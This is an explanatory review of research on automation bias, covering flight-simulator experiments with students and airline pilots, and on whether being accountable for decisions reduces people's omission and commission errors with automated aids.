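# Accountability and automation bias: does having to answer for a decision reduce errors made with automated aids?

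## Automation bias and what it means to hold someone accountable

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the other information available. The aid may be a cockpit alarm, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or an AI model that ranks job applicants. Such a system is called a decision aid. It alerts or advises a person, who makes the decision. Most decision aids are right most of the time, which is why people install them and probably also why people get out of the habit of checking them.

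The bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, if a driver's navigation app doesn't warn her that the bridge ahead is closed and she drives past roadside notices about the closure, she makes an omission error. If the app directs her the wrong way into a one-way street and she turns in past the no-entry sign, she makes a commission error.

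Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. If the street had no sign, the driver would still have gone the wrong way, but she would have had nothing to check the app against. They would also exclude errors by an operator whose workload left no time to look. Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting, such as looking at the sign before turning.

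An early demonstration of automation bias came from a 1992 flight simulator experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did, compared with one quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. Within a few years, psychologists were trying to reduce such errors by telling people they would have to answer for their decisions. Whether this works depends a good deal on why people stop checking.

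### The same task with and without an aid

To show that an automated aid causes people to miss things, an experimenter needs a comparison group that does the same job without the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) included such a group in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. The work was part of a research programme for NASA, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes the procedure in detail in *Automation*, her final report to the agency.

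Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes on W/PANES, a NASA program that simulates the tracking and monitoring work of flying an airliner. The screen was divided into four quadrants. In the top right, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. This task was continuous and took most of the student's attention. In the lower right, the aircraft moved across a map, and the student pressed a button each time it passed a marked point, to simulate reporting the position by radio. The lower left showed gauges. When one gauge entered its red zone, the student pressed the matching button, and when three did so together, the student pressed a reset button. The top left showed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which reported events and recommended responses. Half the students had the aid, while the other half relied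 on the gauges and map alone.

The eight trials contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message on six and gave a wrong directive on another six, so it was 94% reliable at announcing events and 94% reliable in what it recommended. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways. They also told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Every aided student remembered this afterwards, so they knew to believe the gauges when the aid disagreed with them.

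Aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unflagged events, while unaided students missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. The scoring was lenient, since any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly half followed five or six.

The students did better overall with the aid. Over all 100 events, the aided group made 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided group made 83.03 correct responses and the unaided group 71.85. Skitka and colleagues stress in their abstract that unaided participants did better at monitoring, which is true for the events that the aid missed but not for the total.

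By a rough estimate from the totals, the aid added about an eighth of a correct response for each event it handled properly and subtracted about half of one for each event it mishandled. Failing on one event in five would have eliminated the gain, assuming that the students went on treating the aid the same way.

The participants were undergraduates pressing buttons in a cubicle for course credit, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how airline crews would perform. The comparison between the groups is much harder to dismiss, because generally inattentive students would have missed the same events without an aid, and the unaided students hardly missed any.

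### Three explanations

The aided students followed most of the aid's wrong directives, but when asked afterwards, they estimated its reliability at about 82%, well below the true figure. This does not fit well with the idea that they trusted the aid blindly.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which drew on an interview with Skitka, gives three explanations from her group for what might contribute to automation bias. The first is that people take a short cut, because scanning gauges is tedious and the aid is usually right. The second is that people may credit the machine with superior judgment and obey it as they would an authority. The third is social loafing, the tendency to work less hard on a shared task than alone (people even cheer less loudly in a group). People who share monitoring with a computer might leave some of the responsibility to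 it, as they would with a colleague.

Skitka looked for evidence of these causes in a questionnaire the students completed after the last trial. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors. The correlation was .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Believing that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly, at .44 for omission and .59 for commission.

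A correlation of .66 is high for a questionnaire measure, but it comes from 39 students and is hard to interpret. The students answered after they had done the task. Someone who had let the aid handle the gauges for an hour might well agree that it had taken over her job, and her answer would then describe what she did, not why she did it. The figures also cannot show whether shed responsibility or belief in the aid explains the correlation, because the same students may have scored high on both.

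There is better evidence on whether people think computers know best. Skitka ran three further studies in which participants read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant and chose between a computer's recommendation and what the gauges indicated. This time participants didn't have to look for the information, because they were shown both recommendations and how reliable each source was. In the aircraft study they went with whichever source was more reliable. If they simply rated computers above gauges, they should have sided with the computer here too.

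With the car and the power plant, participants did show a different bias, towards taking action. In the power plant study, a score of +1 meant always following the computer and −1 meant always following the gauges. The average was .36 when the computer called for action and −.38 when the gauges did, so on average participants favoured whichever source called for action, and by about the same amount.

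Skitka concluded that people in the simulator mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence, rather than looking at it and discounting it. The scenario studies made the right answer fairly easy to find, so they don't rule out deference to machines in messier settings. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both, calling it weak automation bias when a person never consults the contrary evidence and strong automation bias when a person knows of it and defers to the machine anyway. The two need different remedies, because people who don't look need a reason to do so, and those who look but still defer need a reason to trust their own reading.

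### Responsible and accountable

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to someone else. In *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) describe three conditions for it. The person must have an audience whose opinion matters to her. She must think this audience might evaluate what she did and ask for an explanation, even if the evaluation never takes place. And a reward or penalty must depend on the evaluation.

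People most often confuse accountability with responsibility. The usual distinction is that accountability requires an audience outside the person. A radiologist alone on a night shift is responsible for the scan in front of her, and she is also accountable for it if she expects a colleague to ask in the morning how she arrived at her reading.

Skitka notes that people in her group's experiments routinely missed events that the aid did not flag, even after being told in training that they were primarily responsible for every decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) similarly found that in a hiring task, telling people they were responsible did not make them check an AI system's recommendations more, but warning them of system errors did.

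To study accountability, an experimenter has to give participants an audience, or at least lead them to expect one. An accountability manipulation is an instruction or arrangement that makes some participants accountable and others not. For example, the experimenter might tell half of them that they will be interviewed about their decisions after the task.

Accountability manipulations can differ in what a person has to answer for and in whether they make her feel accountable. Process accountability requires her to justify how she reached a decision, whatever the result, while outcome accountability requires her to answer for how good the result was, whatever her method. Hall and colleagues describe accountability as a state of mind more than a state of affairs, and two people who hear the same instruction can interpret it differently. Felt accountability is how accountable a person reports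 feeling, which may differ from what the experimenter arranged.

Given the three explanations, accountability looked like a natural remedy. If people skip the gauges to save effort, the prospect of having to explain a missed warning makes the shortcut less appealing. If they have handed responsibility to the computer, asking them for the explanation makes them responsible again. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability in a simulated cockpit as a way to remove the bias, and a larger experiment with students followed in 2000.

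Accountability is a less suitable remedy if automation bias arises because people treat the machine as an authority. Having to explain a decision does nothing to correct an inflated view of a computer, and if the audience shares that view, "the system recommended it" may be the best excuse available. Someone who reasons this way will follow the aid more closely when accountable. This is called defensive deference, which means following an aid because that choice is easier to defend afterwards rather than because one judges it correct.

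### When fewer commission errors make decisions worse

Suppose accountability does cut commission errors. It still does not follow that people decide better, and a small example shows why.

Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 90. A person using it follows 98% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. She gets 88.2 of the 90 cases correct, plus 3 of the other 10 (rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gives the right answer), for a total of 91.2. If she is then held accountable and follows only 40% of the wrong advice, her commission errors fall from 7 to 4, but her new total also depends on how much of the right advice she still follows.

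| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Commission errors | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 98% | 70% | 7 | 1.8 | 91.2 |
| After, by better checking | 98% | 40% | 4 | 1.8 | 94.2 |
| After, by general distrust | 90% | 40% | 4 | 9 | 87 |

If she checked more, she caught three more of the aid's mistakes and rejected no more good advice than before. If she only became warier of the aid, she caught the same three but also rejected about seven more pieces of good advice. Her score then fell to 87, below the 90 that someone would get by following the aid every time. An experimenter who counted only commission errors would record the same improvement in both cases.

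Right advice is much more common than wrong advice, so how often she follows it has a larger effect on her accuracy. If *a* is the share of right advice that she follows and *b* the share of wrong advice, she makes 90*a* + 10(1 − *b*) correct decisions out of 100. Lowering *a* by one percentage point loses nine times as many correct decisions as lowering *b* by one point gains. Cutting *b* from 70% to 40% adds three correct decisions, but a fall in *a* from 98% to just under 95% cancels that gain. Indiscriminate suspicion is therefore more likely to reduce her accuracy when the aid is more reliable.

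Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Only the better checker in the table has improved at this.

Under-reliance is also common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When a person's own answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right, the person switched in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. By contrast, the students in the flight simulator followed about 65% of the wrong directives.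 The most likely reason for the difference is that the people in these datasets were already judging each case for themselves, whereas the students had to take their attention off the joystick task to form an opinion at all.

Berger and colleagues separate people's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general willingness to take advice, which a simple error count combines. They found that people had too little of both. People disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13%. On those figures, they made roughly 14 errors in every 100 decisions by rejecting good advice and fewer than 3 by accepting bad advice. If expecting to justify their decisions had only made these people more sceptical of the AI, they would have accepted less bad advice but rejected more good advice, which was already the more common error.

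## What theory predicts when people expect to justify themselves

Someone who knows that she will have to explain a decision might check the evidence more carefully. She might instead work out what her questioner wants to hear, or decide as she always does and put her effort into a good excuse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a theory of when people respond in each of these ways, and Linda Skitka helped him test it some years before she began running experiments with flight simulators.

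### Agreeing, self-criticism and self-defence

Tetlock published the theory in a 1985 essay. According to a summary in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, he objected that psychologists were studying decisions as if people made them in isolation. He suggested thinking of the decision-maker as a politician who wants to keep the approval of those she answers to. He also assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can, so she satisfies her audience in whatever way is easiest.

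People who expect to justify a decision may already know their audience's opinion. If they haven't yet taken a position, the easiest thing is to adopt that opinion, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If they don't know the opinion, they may instead try to anticipate objections and answer them in advance. He calls this preemptive self-criticism. If they have already committed themselves, changing their minds would be embarrassing, so they engage in defensive bolstering, looking for reasons why they were right.

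For example, a loan officer whose manager trusts the bank's credit-scoring program can go along with the score. If she doesn't know the manager's opinion of the program, her safest option is to read the application. If she has already turned the applicant down, she will probably search the file for reasons to justify the decision. People can also combine these strategies, for instance by guessing what the manager thinks and still reading the application.

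Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the theory on 325 people, who gave their opinions on four political issues, such as capital punishment, and wrote down their thoughts about each. Half wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions and half afterwards. The experimenters promised some participants confidentiality and told the others to expect a taped discussion in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A one-sided statement scored 1, and "I'm of two minds on this issue", with a reason for each side, scored 3.

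Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected to face someone of unknown views averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for those promised confidentiality. Among people who gave their opinions first, those expecting the discussion averaged lower than the confidential group, at 1.39 compared with 1.64. Committing to an opinion made people's thinking more one-sided only when they also expected to defend it; the two confidential groups scored about the same. As the theory implies, some participants who knew their partner's politics shifted their stated opinions in that direction, but only if they had written their thoughts first.

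Everyone who expected the discussion knew about it before giving an opinion. Advance warning evidently doesn't help much if people commit to an opinion before thinking it through.

The effects are fairly small. Even in the most thoughtful group, the average person fell well short of clearly acknowledging two sides. The question of capital punishment also has no correct answer, so the experiment can show that people thought more but not that they judged better.

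### What an accountability manipulation contains

The people who expected a discussion also signed their names, while those in the confidential group used a five-digit code and believed that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers. The groups therefore differed in several respects. In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) distinguish four components of an accountability manipulation: another person is present or watching, someone can identify who gave which answer, participants expect to be evaluated, and they expect to have to give reasons.

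Workplaces often have some of these components without the others. Software that records which nurse dismissed which alert makes her identifiable, but she may doubt that anyone reads the log. A manager who does read it may count the dismissals without asking her why.

In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) examined which component of accountability matters. They had students write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and grade it themselves. Students who expected to defend their grades to a graduate student with several writing awards gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, while those who believed their grades were anonymous gave themselves 6.82. In further experiments, the researchers traced the difference to identifiability. People who could be identified expected to be evaluated, so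 they focused on their weaknesses and graded themselves lower.

If the same is true of automated aids, an operator might become more careful because someone will evaluate her work under her name, whether or not she has to explain it. But modesty in front of an expert would be enough to produce the result. Lowering a grade also takes no effort, while discovering that an aid is wrong requires the operator to check other information.

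Having to give reasons does seem to matter for some judgments. People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Tetlock and colleagues report that this tendency became weaker when people expected to justify their views, but stronger when they expected only to pass those views on to someone who knew nothing about the subject. Requiring justification also had a different effect from raising the stakes. In another experiment they describe, people became less overconfident when they had to justify a judgment, but more overconfident when the experimenters made it seem more important.

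### When people think more carefully

Aleksovska et al. (2019) found 266 accountability experiments in 211 studies up to 2016. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) had reviewed earlier results, which looked contradictory, and tried to work out when accountability helps. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and if they don't know their audience's views. People also need to believe that the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment.

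People who read through evidence often give too much weight to whatever they read first. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability eliminated this bias in Tetlock's murder-trial experiment and improved recall of the evidence, but only for people who knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. Presumably the others had already interpreted the later evidence to fit their first impression and could not read it afresh.

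The conditions on the audience make sense if people look for the easiest way to satisfy it. A questioner who knows little about the subject will accept a weak explanation, and one who wants a particular answer gives people a reason to supply it. Legitimacy is a little different, because people who think the questions are none of the audience's business may resent having to answer and make less effort.

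Greater pressure to justify a decision does not make up for missing the conditions under which accountability helps. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

Few workplaces are likely to meet all these conditions. Employees usually have a good idea what their managers think, and they tend to be questioned after something has gone wrong. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgment.

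### When careful thought helps

Thinking more carefully improves a judgment only if carelessness was the problem. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability reduces biases caused by inattention, if people could correct them using information they already have. It does little to reduce errors that people would need training to avoid.

Suppose one scan in 100 shows a cancer, and an aid flags 90% of the scans with cancer and 9% of those without. In 1,000 scans, it flags 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the other 990, so only about one flag in eleven is right. A doctor who has never learned to do this calculation might think that a flagged scan is 90% likely to show cancer. If she expects a colleague to question her, she may think about the scan longer, but she still won't know how to do the calculation.

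Accountability can also make a bias worse, especially if the biased choice is the easiest one to justify. Accountable people may also try so hard to consider everything that they use information they should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with 160 students, who predicted the grade point average of a student called Robert. All of them were told how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Some also read irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Half the students expected a taped interview afterwards.

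The experimenters told students that the average grade was 3.0 and to predict 3.0 if they found nothing useful. The table shows how far the students' predictions were from 3.0.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Irrelevant facts made everyone's predictions less extreme, but accountable students nearly ignored the one useful fact they had. In their notes, they tried hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One inferred from Robert's cheerfulness that he was superficial and therefore had poor grades.

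In another group, where the additional facts did bear on Robert's grades and pointed the same way as his study hours, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others, by 0.78 points against 0.67. This suggests that accountable students weren't just playing safe by staying near the average. Students could reasonably have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't mention tennis without a reason. That may explain part of the result, although the experimenters had said that the information might not be useful. A second task, about whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced much the same pattern.

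Tetlock and Boettger conclude that accountability made students use more information without making them better at judging which information was useful. If a decision aid is right 90% of the time, its advice is often the most useful fact available, but an accountable user might talk herself out of following it because of details that don't matter.

### Predictions for people with automated aids

The clearest prediction is that accountability should reduce omission errors caused by lapses in attention. The students in Skitka's simulator only had to look at the gauges and the map to catch what the aid missed. Students who expect from the start to explain their performance to someone whose views they don't know should look more often and miss fewer events, as long as the joystick task leaves them enough attention.

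Accountability should also reduce commission errors that people make because they follow the aid without checking anything else. The effect may be weaker than for omission errors, though, because a student who follows a wrong directive can blame the computer, while one who misses an event the aid didn't flag has little excuse.

Accountability is less likely to help people who look at the gauge and still follow the automated aid because they believe it is more reliable. An operator who thinks harder about why the two differ might only find better reasons to trust the aid. Accurate information about how often the aid fails seems more promising.

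Defensive deference becomes more likely if people believe that their audience respects the aid. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) simulated a meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. She found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A doctor whose hospital has just spent a lot of money on a diagnostic system might assume that agreeing with it is safe. She would then make more commission errors but also follow more of the system's correct advice, so her overall accuracy could rise or fall. If her colleagues despised the system, she would have an incentive to disagree with it.

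The order of events should also matter. Someone who records her own judgment before seeing the aid's advice has a position to defend, so accountability may make her less willing to accept a correction. If she acts on the advice immediately and thinks about it afterwards, she is more likely to defend the aid. These predictions extend Tetlock's findings about political opinions to a different kind of decision, but a person may feel much less attached to her reading of a gauge than to her views on capital punishment.

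So far the gauges have been easy to read. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss ambiguous evidence, using the example of intelligence analysts who judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. Because some guilty countries look innocent and some innocent ones look guilty, analysts will get some cases wrong however much pressure they are under. But pressure can change how much evidence they require before they raise the alarm, which affects whether they miss real threats or accuse innocent countries.

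The same could happen in a cockpit with unreliable instruments. A pilot who dreads having to explain a missed engine fire may shut down engines on weaker evidence. She would miss fewer fires but shut down more healthy engines, without checking her instruments any more carefully.

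## The student flight-simulation experiments

The idea of using accountability to reduce automation bias goes back to at least 1994, when Heers, Marchioro and colleagues published a one-page paper on it, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*. The student experiment that reviewers now cite appeared in 2000, in *Accountability and automation bias*, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Mosier and Skitka had worked together on the NASA programme for several years.

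### Four things to answer for

The 181 participants, none of them pilots, each completed five trials of the simulated flight task, steering with a joystick while an imperfect automated aid reported events on the gauges and the map. The experimenters told four groups that they would have to justify how they had done in an interview afterwards. One group was accountable for its overall performance, another for the accuracy of its responses, a third for how quickly it responded, and a fourth for its tracking, meaning how closely it kept the aircraft lined up with the moving circle. The experimenters told a fifth group, which was not accountable, that they would not record its performance.

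The experimenters also gave students a second monitor for checking the aid's messages and recorded their checks, because an error count alone can't distinguish better checking from general distrust of the aid.

| Accountable for | Omission and commission errors | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Fewer | More |
| Accuracy | Fewer | More |
| Response speed | No reduction | Less |
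| Tracking | No reduction | Less |

*Each row is a comparison with the group that was not accountable.*

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviews this literature and cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. It did so in only two of the four accountable groups. The other two groups, who had to answer for speed or tracking, also expected an interview but checked the aid less than students who thought nobody was recording their performance.

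This is probably because students who expect to explain slow responses or poor tracking have little reason to worry about whether the aid is right. In the version of the task that Skitka describes in her NASA report, a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. Students concerned about speed will want to press the button as soon as the message appears, because checking takes time, and those concerned about tracking will want to keep their eyes on the circle.

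This result weakens the case that accountability makes people more careful in general. All four groups knew about the interview before they started, which is one of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock expect people to think harder. But Tetlock's participants usually had one judgment to make and could give it their full attention. In the simulator, students had to divide their time between parts of the screen, and they seem to have spent it on whatever the interview would cover. An emergency call handler who has to explain every slow answer but hardly ever a wrong one is in much the same position as the speed group.

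Wilkins lists as an open question whether accountability can direct people's effort towards a particular goal, such as navigation for a drone operator. The 2000 experiment suggests that it can, and that it can just as easily direct effort away from checking.

The students also needed some spare attention for accountability to improve their checking, and they probably had it. In Skitka's earlier comparison, the aided students watched the gauges less closely than the unaided students, but their tracking was not significantly better. They also found the task just as difficult and reported the same effort. If the aid had freed their attention for steering, their tracking scores should have been higher. Students could therefore plausibly look at the gauges more often without flying noticeably worse, although a demanding enough task would presumably leave them no attention to spare.

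Burdick and colleagues had reported a similar result at a conference in 1996, using two samples, one of them students. People who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. The same two goals worked in the 2000 paper, by three of the same four researchers, so the student data may well overlap. It would be a mistake to count the two papers as independent confirmations.

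The 1996 comparison is also weaker evidence in one respect, because it concerns people who "perceived themselves as accountable", who may not be the ones the experimenters made accountable. A conscientious student is more likely both to feel accountable for her performance and to look at the gauges. She would make fewer errors than her classmates even if feeling accountable had no effect. Comparing groups as the experimenters assigned them avoids this problem.

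### Failing to look and deferring

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of attention. They argued that commission errors come partly from failing to take in the other information and partly from believing that the automated aid has better judgment.

The difference comes from what the aid does. When it fails to announce an event, it gives a student little to defer to, and she misses the event because she wasn't looking. When it gives a wrong directive, she may follow it without looking at the gauge, or she may look and defer to the aid anyway. Researchers can't tell these last two cases apart without some record of what students checked.

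This conclusion differs somewhat from the one in Skitka's NASA report. The report attributed commission errors mainly to not looking at the gauges, because participants in the scenario studies on average favoured neither the computer nor the gauges.

In the aircraft scenario, participants made 18 choices, each scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. A group average of zero could come from combining people who trust computers too much with people who trust them too little, and individual averages did cluster around +.33 and −.33. At first sight, the people around +.33 seem to defer to machines.

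But the two clusters could also come from people who always followed the more reliable source and had a habit for breaking ties. In six of the 18 choices, the computer and the gauges were equally reliable. In the other twelve, the computer was more reliable six times and the gauges six times, so a person who always followed the more reliable source would score zero on those choices. If she then sided with the computer in all six ties, her average would be 6/18, or .33. If she sided with the gauges in every tie, it would be −.33. The clusters therefore provide little evidence that anyone preferred a computer they knew to be less reliable.

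That makes deference in the simulator a little puzzling, since students there knew the gauges were always right. People may credit a machine with superior judgment when they have a few seconds and a joystick to attend to, but not when they have time to compare two percentages. A student might also misread a gauge, or check it only after pressing the button. In either case a record would show that she had checked, and it would be wrong to say she had deferred.

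A preference for action is another possible explanation, because the aid's wrong directives often called for a response when the gauges required none. But Skitka notes that students who had correctly pressed the reset button many times when three gauges went red together would press a different button if the aid told them to. Both choices were actions, so a preference for action can't explain why they chose the wrong one.

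### Telling students to verify

Skitka tried telling students to check the gauges, a more direct approach than an interview, in another experiment with the same simulator. The 144 students worked in 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. The crews completed four trials containing six events that the aid didn't announce and six wrong directives.

The experimenters gave three kinds of training. The normal version told students that they could check the aid's directives against the other instruments, and the second told them that they must. The third told students to verify every directive, explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

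The on-screen prompt made no difference to either kind of error. The crews saw it with every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help them tell which ones to check, and people tend to ignore a label that never changes. It also couldn't help with events that the aid failed to announce, because it appeared only with the aid's messages.

The type of training did affect commission errors.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Standard deviation |
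|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 (64%) | 1.61 |
| Must verify | 3.31 (55%) | 2.12 |
| Taught about the bias | 2.59 (43%) | 1.72 |

Skitka concludes that the instruction to verify had no effect, while teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors compared with both other groups. The figures in the table only partly support the second claim. She reports a test statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training, but with 32 crews in each group, the means and standard deviations give roughly 3.8. Differences that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so training probably had some effect. The trained crews' mean of 2.59 is convincingly lower than 3.84, but not convincingly lower than 3.31. With groups this small and variable, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3.31 and 2.59 about one time in seven. The original test also took account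 of other factors, which could explain some of the discrepancy between the two test statistics, but not much of it if those factors had no significant effects, as she reports.

It is hard to say what made the training work, because the students who learned about the bias were also told to verify, and that instruction alone may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to establish. Kupfer and colleagues describe these students as both taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify, without trying to separate the two, which is probably the safer reading. Even the best-trained crews followed more than two in five wrong directives a few minutes after learning that they should check every directive.

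Training had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports the opposite, that training reduced omission errors. The abstract probably has the two terms swapped, because the NASA report contains the group averages for commission errors and the journal version agrees with it.

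The pattern in the two later accounts also makes more sense. When a wrong directive appears on the screen, a student who has learned about commission errors can take it as a reminder to check. When the aid misses an event, she has to keep looking at the gauges and the map without any prompt, and knowing that she should is apparently not enough to keep her doing it. However, half the crews made no omission errors, which left little room for improvement, and a reduction of about half an error could easily have gone undetected in groups of 32.

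Working in pairs didn't reduce errors either. Crews of two missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong directives as people working alone, although the co-pilot's job included watching for events that the aid had missed. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, to make their workload realistic. Skitka had considered two opposite predictions, because people often perform familiar tasks better with someone else present but are also prone to social loafing, or making less effort in a group. In an experiment she cites by Harkins and Szymanski, people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a computer screen when working in threes as when working alone.

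The result matters for accountability because the presence of another person is one of the components that Lerner and Tetlock distinguish. A pilot with a co-pilot has a witness to her mistakes, but nobody who will evaluate her or ask for her reasons. The co-pilot also shares the blame for a missed event, and so isn't a very demanding audience. If accountability does reduce automation bias, another person's presence alone seems a poor substitute for it.

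The experiments suggest that accountability for the right goal, unlike training, reduced omission errors as well as commission errors. This would fit the idea that expecting an interview keeps people looking throughout the task, with or without a reminder. But the comparison is between two experiments with different control groups, and that difference could be important.

### The group whose performance didn't count

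The experimenters told the control group in the accountability experiment that nobody was recording their performance, which gave those students a special reason to slack off that the crews who received normal training did not have. A student who hears this may reasonably conclude that her results are useless to the researchers and that the trials are a formality.

The accountable groups therefore differed from the control group in more than the interview. Their performance was on record, someone would evaluate it, and it apparently mattered to the research. If accountable students checked more often than the control group, they may have checked more than people normally do, or the control group may have checked less. Only the first possibility would be of much interest to someone deciding whether to introduce accountability in a control room, since operators don't usually believe that their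 work is pointless. Another group with ordinary instructions, and no announcement either way, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The speed and tracking groups provide a partial answer. If a demoralised control group explained the whole effect, every accountable group should have done better than it, but these two did not. Even if the control students had lost motivation, they still checked the instruments more than the students in these two groups, who were trying hard at something else.

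Another difficulty is that the experimenters gave each accountable group a goal along with the interview. The students who expected to justify their accuracy had also learned that accuracy was what mattered. They might have checked just as often if the experimenters had asked them to be accurate without mentioning an interview. The speed and tracking groups show that expecting an interview isn't enough to improve checking, but the experiment can't show that it is necessary, because no group had the goal of accuracy without having to answer for it.

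The crew experiment offers some indirect evidence on whether a goal of accuracy is enough by itself. The experimenters stressed to everyone that their job was to respond correctly and accurately, and nobody expected to justify anything afterwards. The crews with normal training still followed almost two thirds of the wrong directives, and being told that they must verify did not reliably change this. If the goal were enough, the crews might have done better. But a general remark about accuracy during training is a weaker signal than learning that an interviewer will ask only about accuracy, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

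A measure of how accountable the students felt would show, for instance, whether the speed group felt as accountable as the accuracy group but directed their effort at something else, as seems likely, or didn't take the interview seriously. Wilkins found no established measure in the literature, although Burdick and colleagues must have asked about this in some form, since they describe people who saw themselves as accountable.

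In this research programme, telling students that they were responsible had not been enough to reduce automation bias. The groups that improved expected somebody to question them. Later descriptions of the experiment can also mislead readers on this point. Kupfer and colleagues cite it as showing that responsibility for overall performance or accuracy can reduce automation bias. An employer who read only that summary might add a sentence about responsibility to the training manual and expect an improvement.

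Wilkins also objects that the researchers in the earlier studies posed as authority figures and were present during the experiment. People comply more readily with an authority who is nearby, and few workplaces always have one nearby. The researchers' presence probably doesn't explain the differences between the groups, since the students who did worse took part in the same experiment, but it may have made the interview seem more real than a distant manager's review would. However, in Skitka's comparison of students with and without the aid, the experimenter gave the instructions and then went to a separate station, leaving the student alone in a cubicle.

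The effect's duration is also unknown, as Wilkins points out. Five trials are too few to show whether students would keep checking once they were used to the prospect of an interview, or had been through one and found it easy.

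## The airline pilot experiment

The students in these experiments had learned to "fly" only a few minutes before they were tested, and little depended on how they did. Airline pilots have years of practice at reading instruments and know that a mistake can kill people. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave experienced pilots a more realistic version of the test and made some of them accountable.

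The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials and software does much of the navigating. According to Aviation Today, they flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Each pilot flew alone, although airliners normally have two pilots.

The automation failed three times without alerting the pilots. It loaded the wrong altitude, did not carry out a heading change, and loaded the wrong radio frequency. Pilots could catch all three failures by checking the aircraft's behavior on other displays. The pilots missed about 55% of these events.

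The pilots' 55% miss rate was higher than the 41% for Skitka's students, but the events and the cockpit were different, so this doesn't mean that pilots are worse at monitoring. It is also hard to know how much of the 55% was due to the automation, because no pilots flew the same route without it. The later study with students was the first to make that comparison directly.

The flights also tested whether pilots would make a commission error. The aircraft's central warning system, EICAS, falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but none of those indicators showed one. Every pilot shut down the engine (virtually every pilot, according to Aviation Today).

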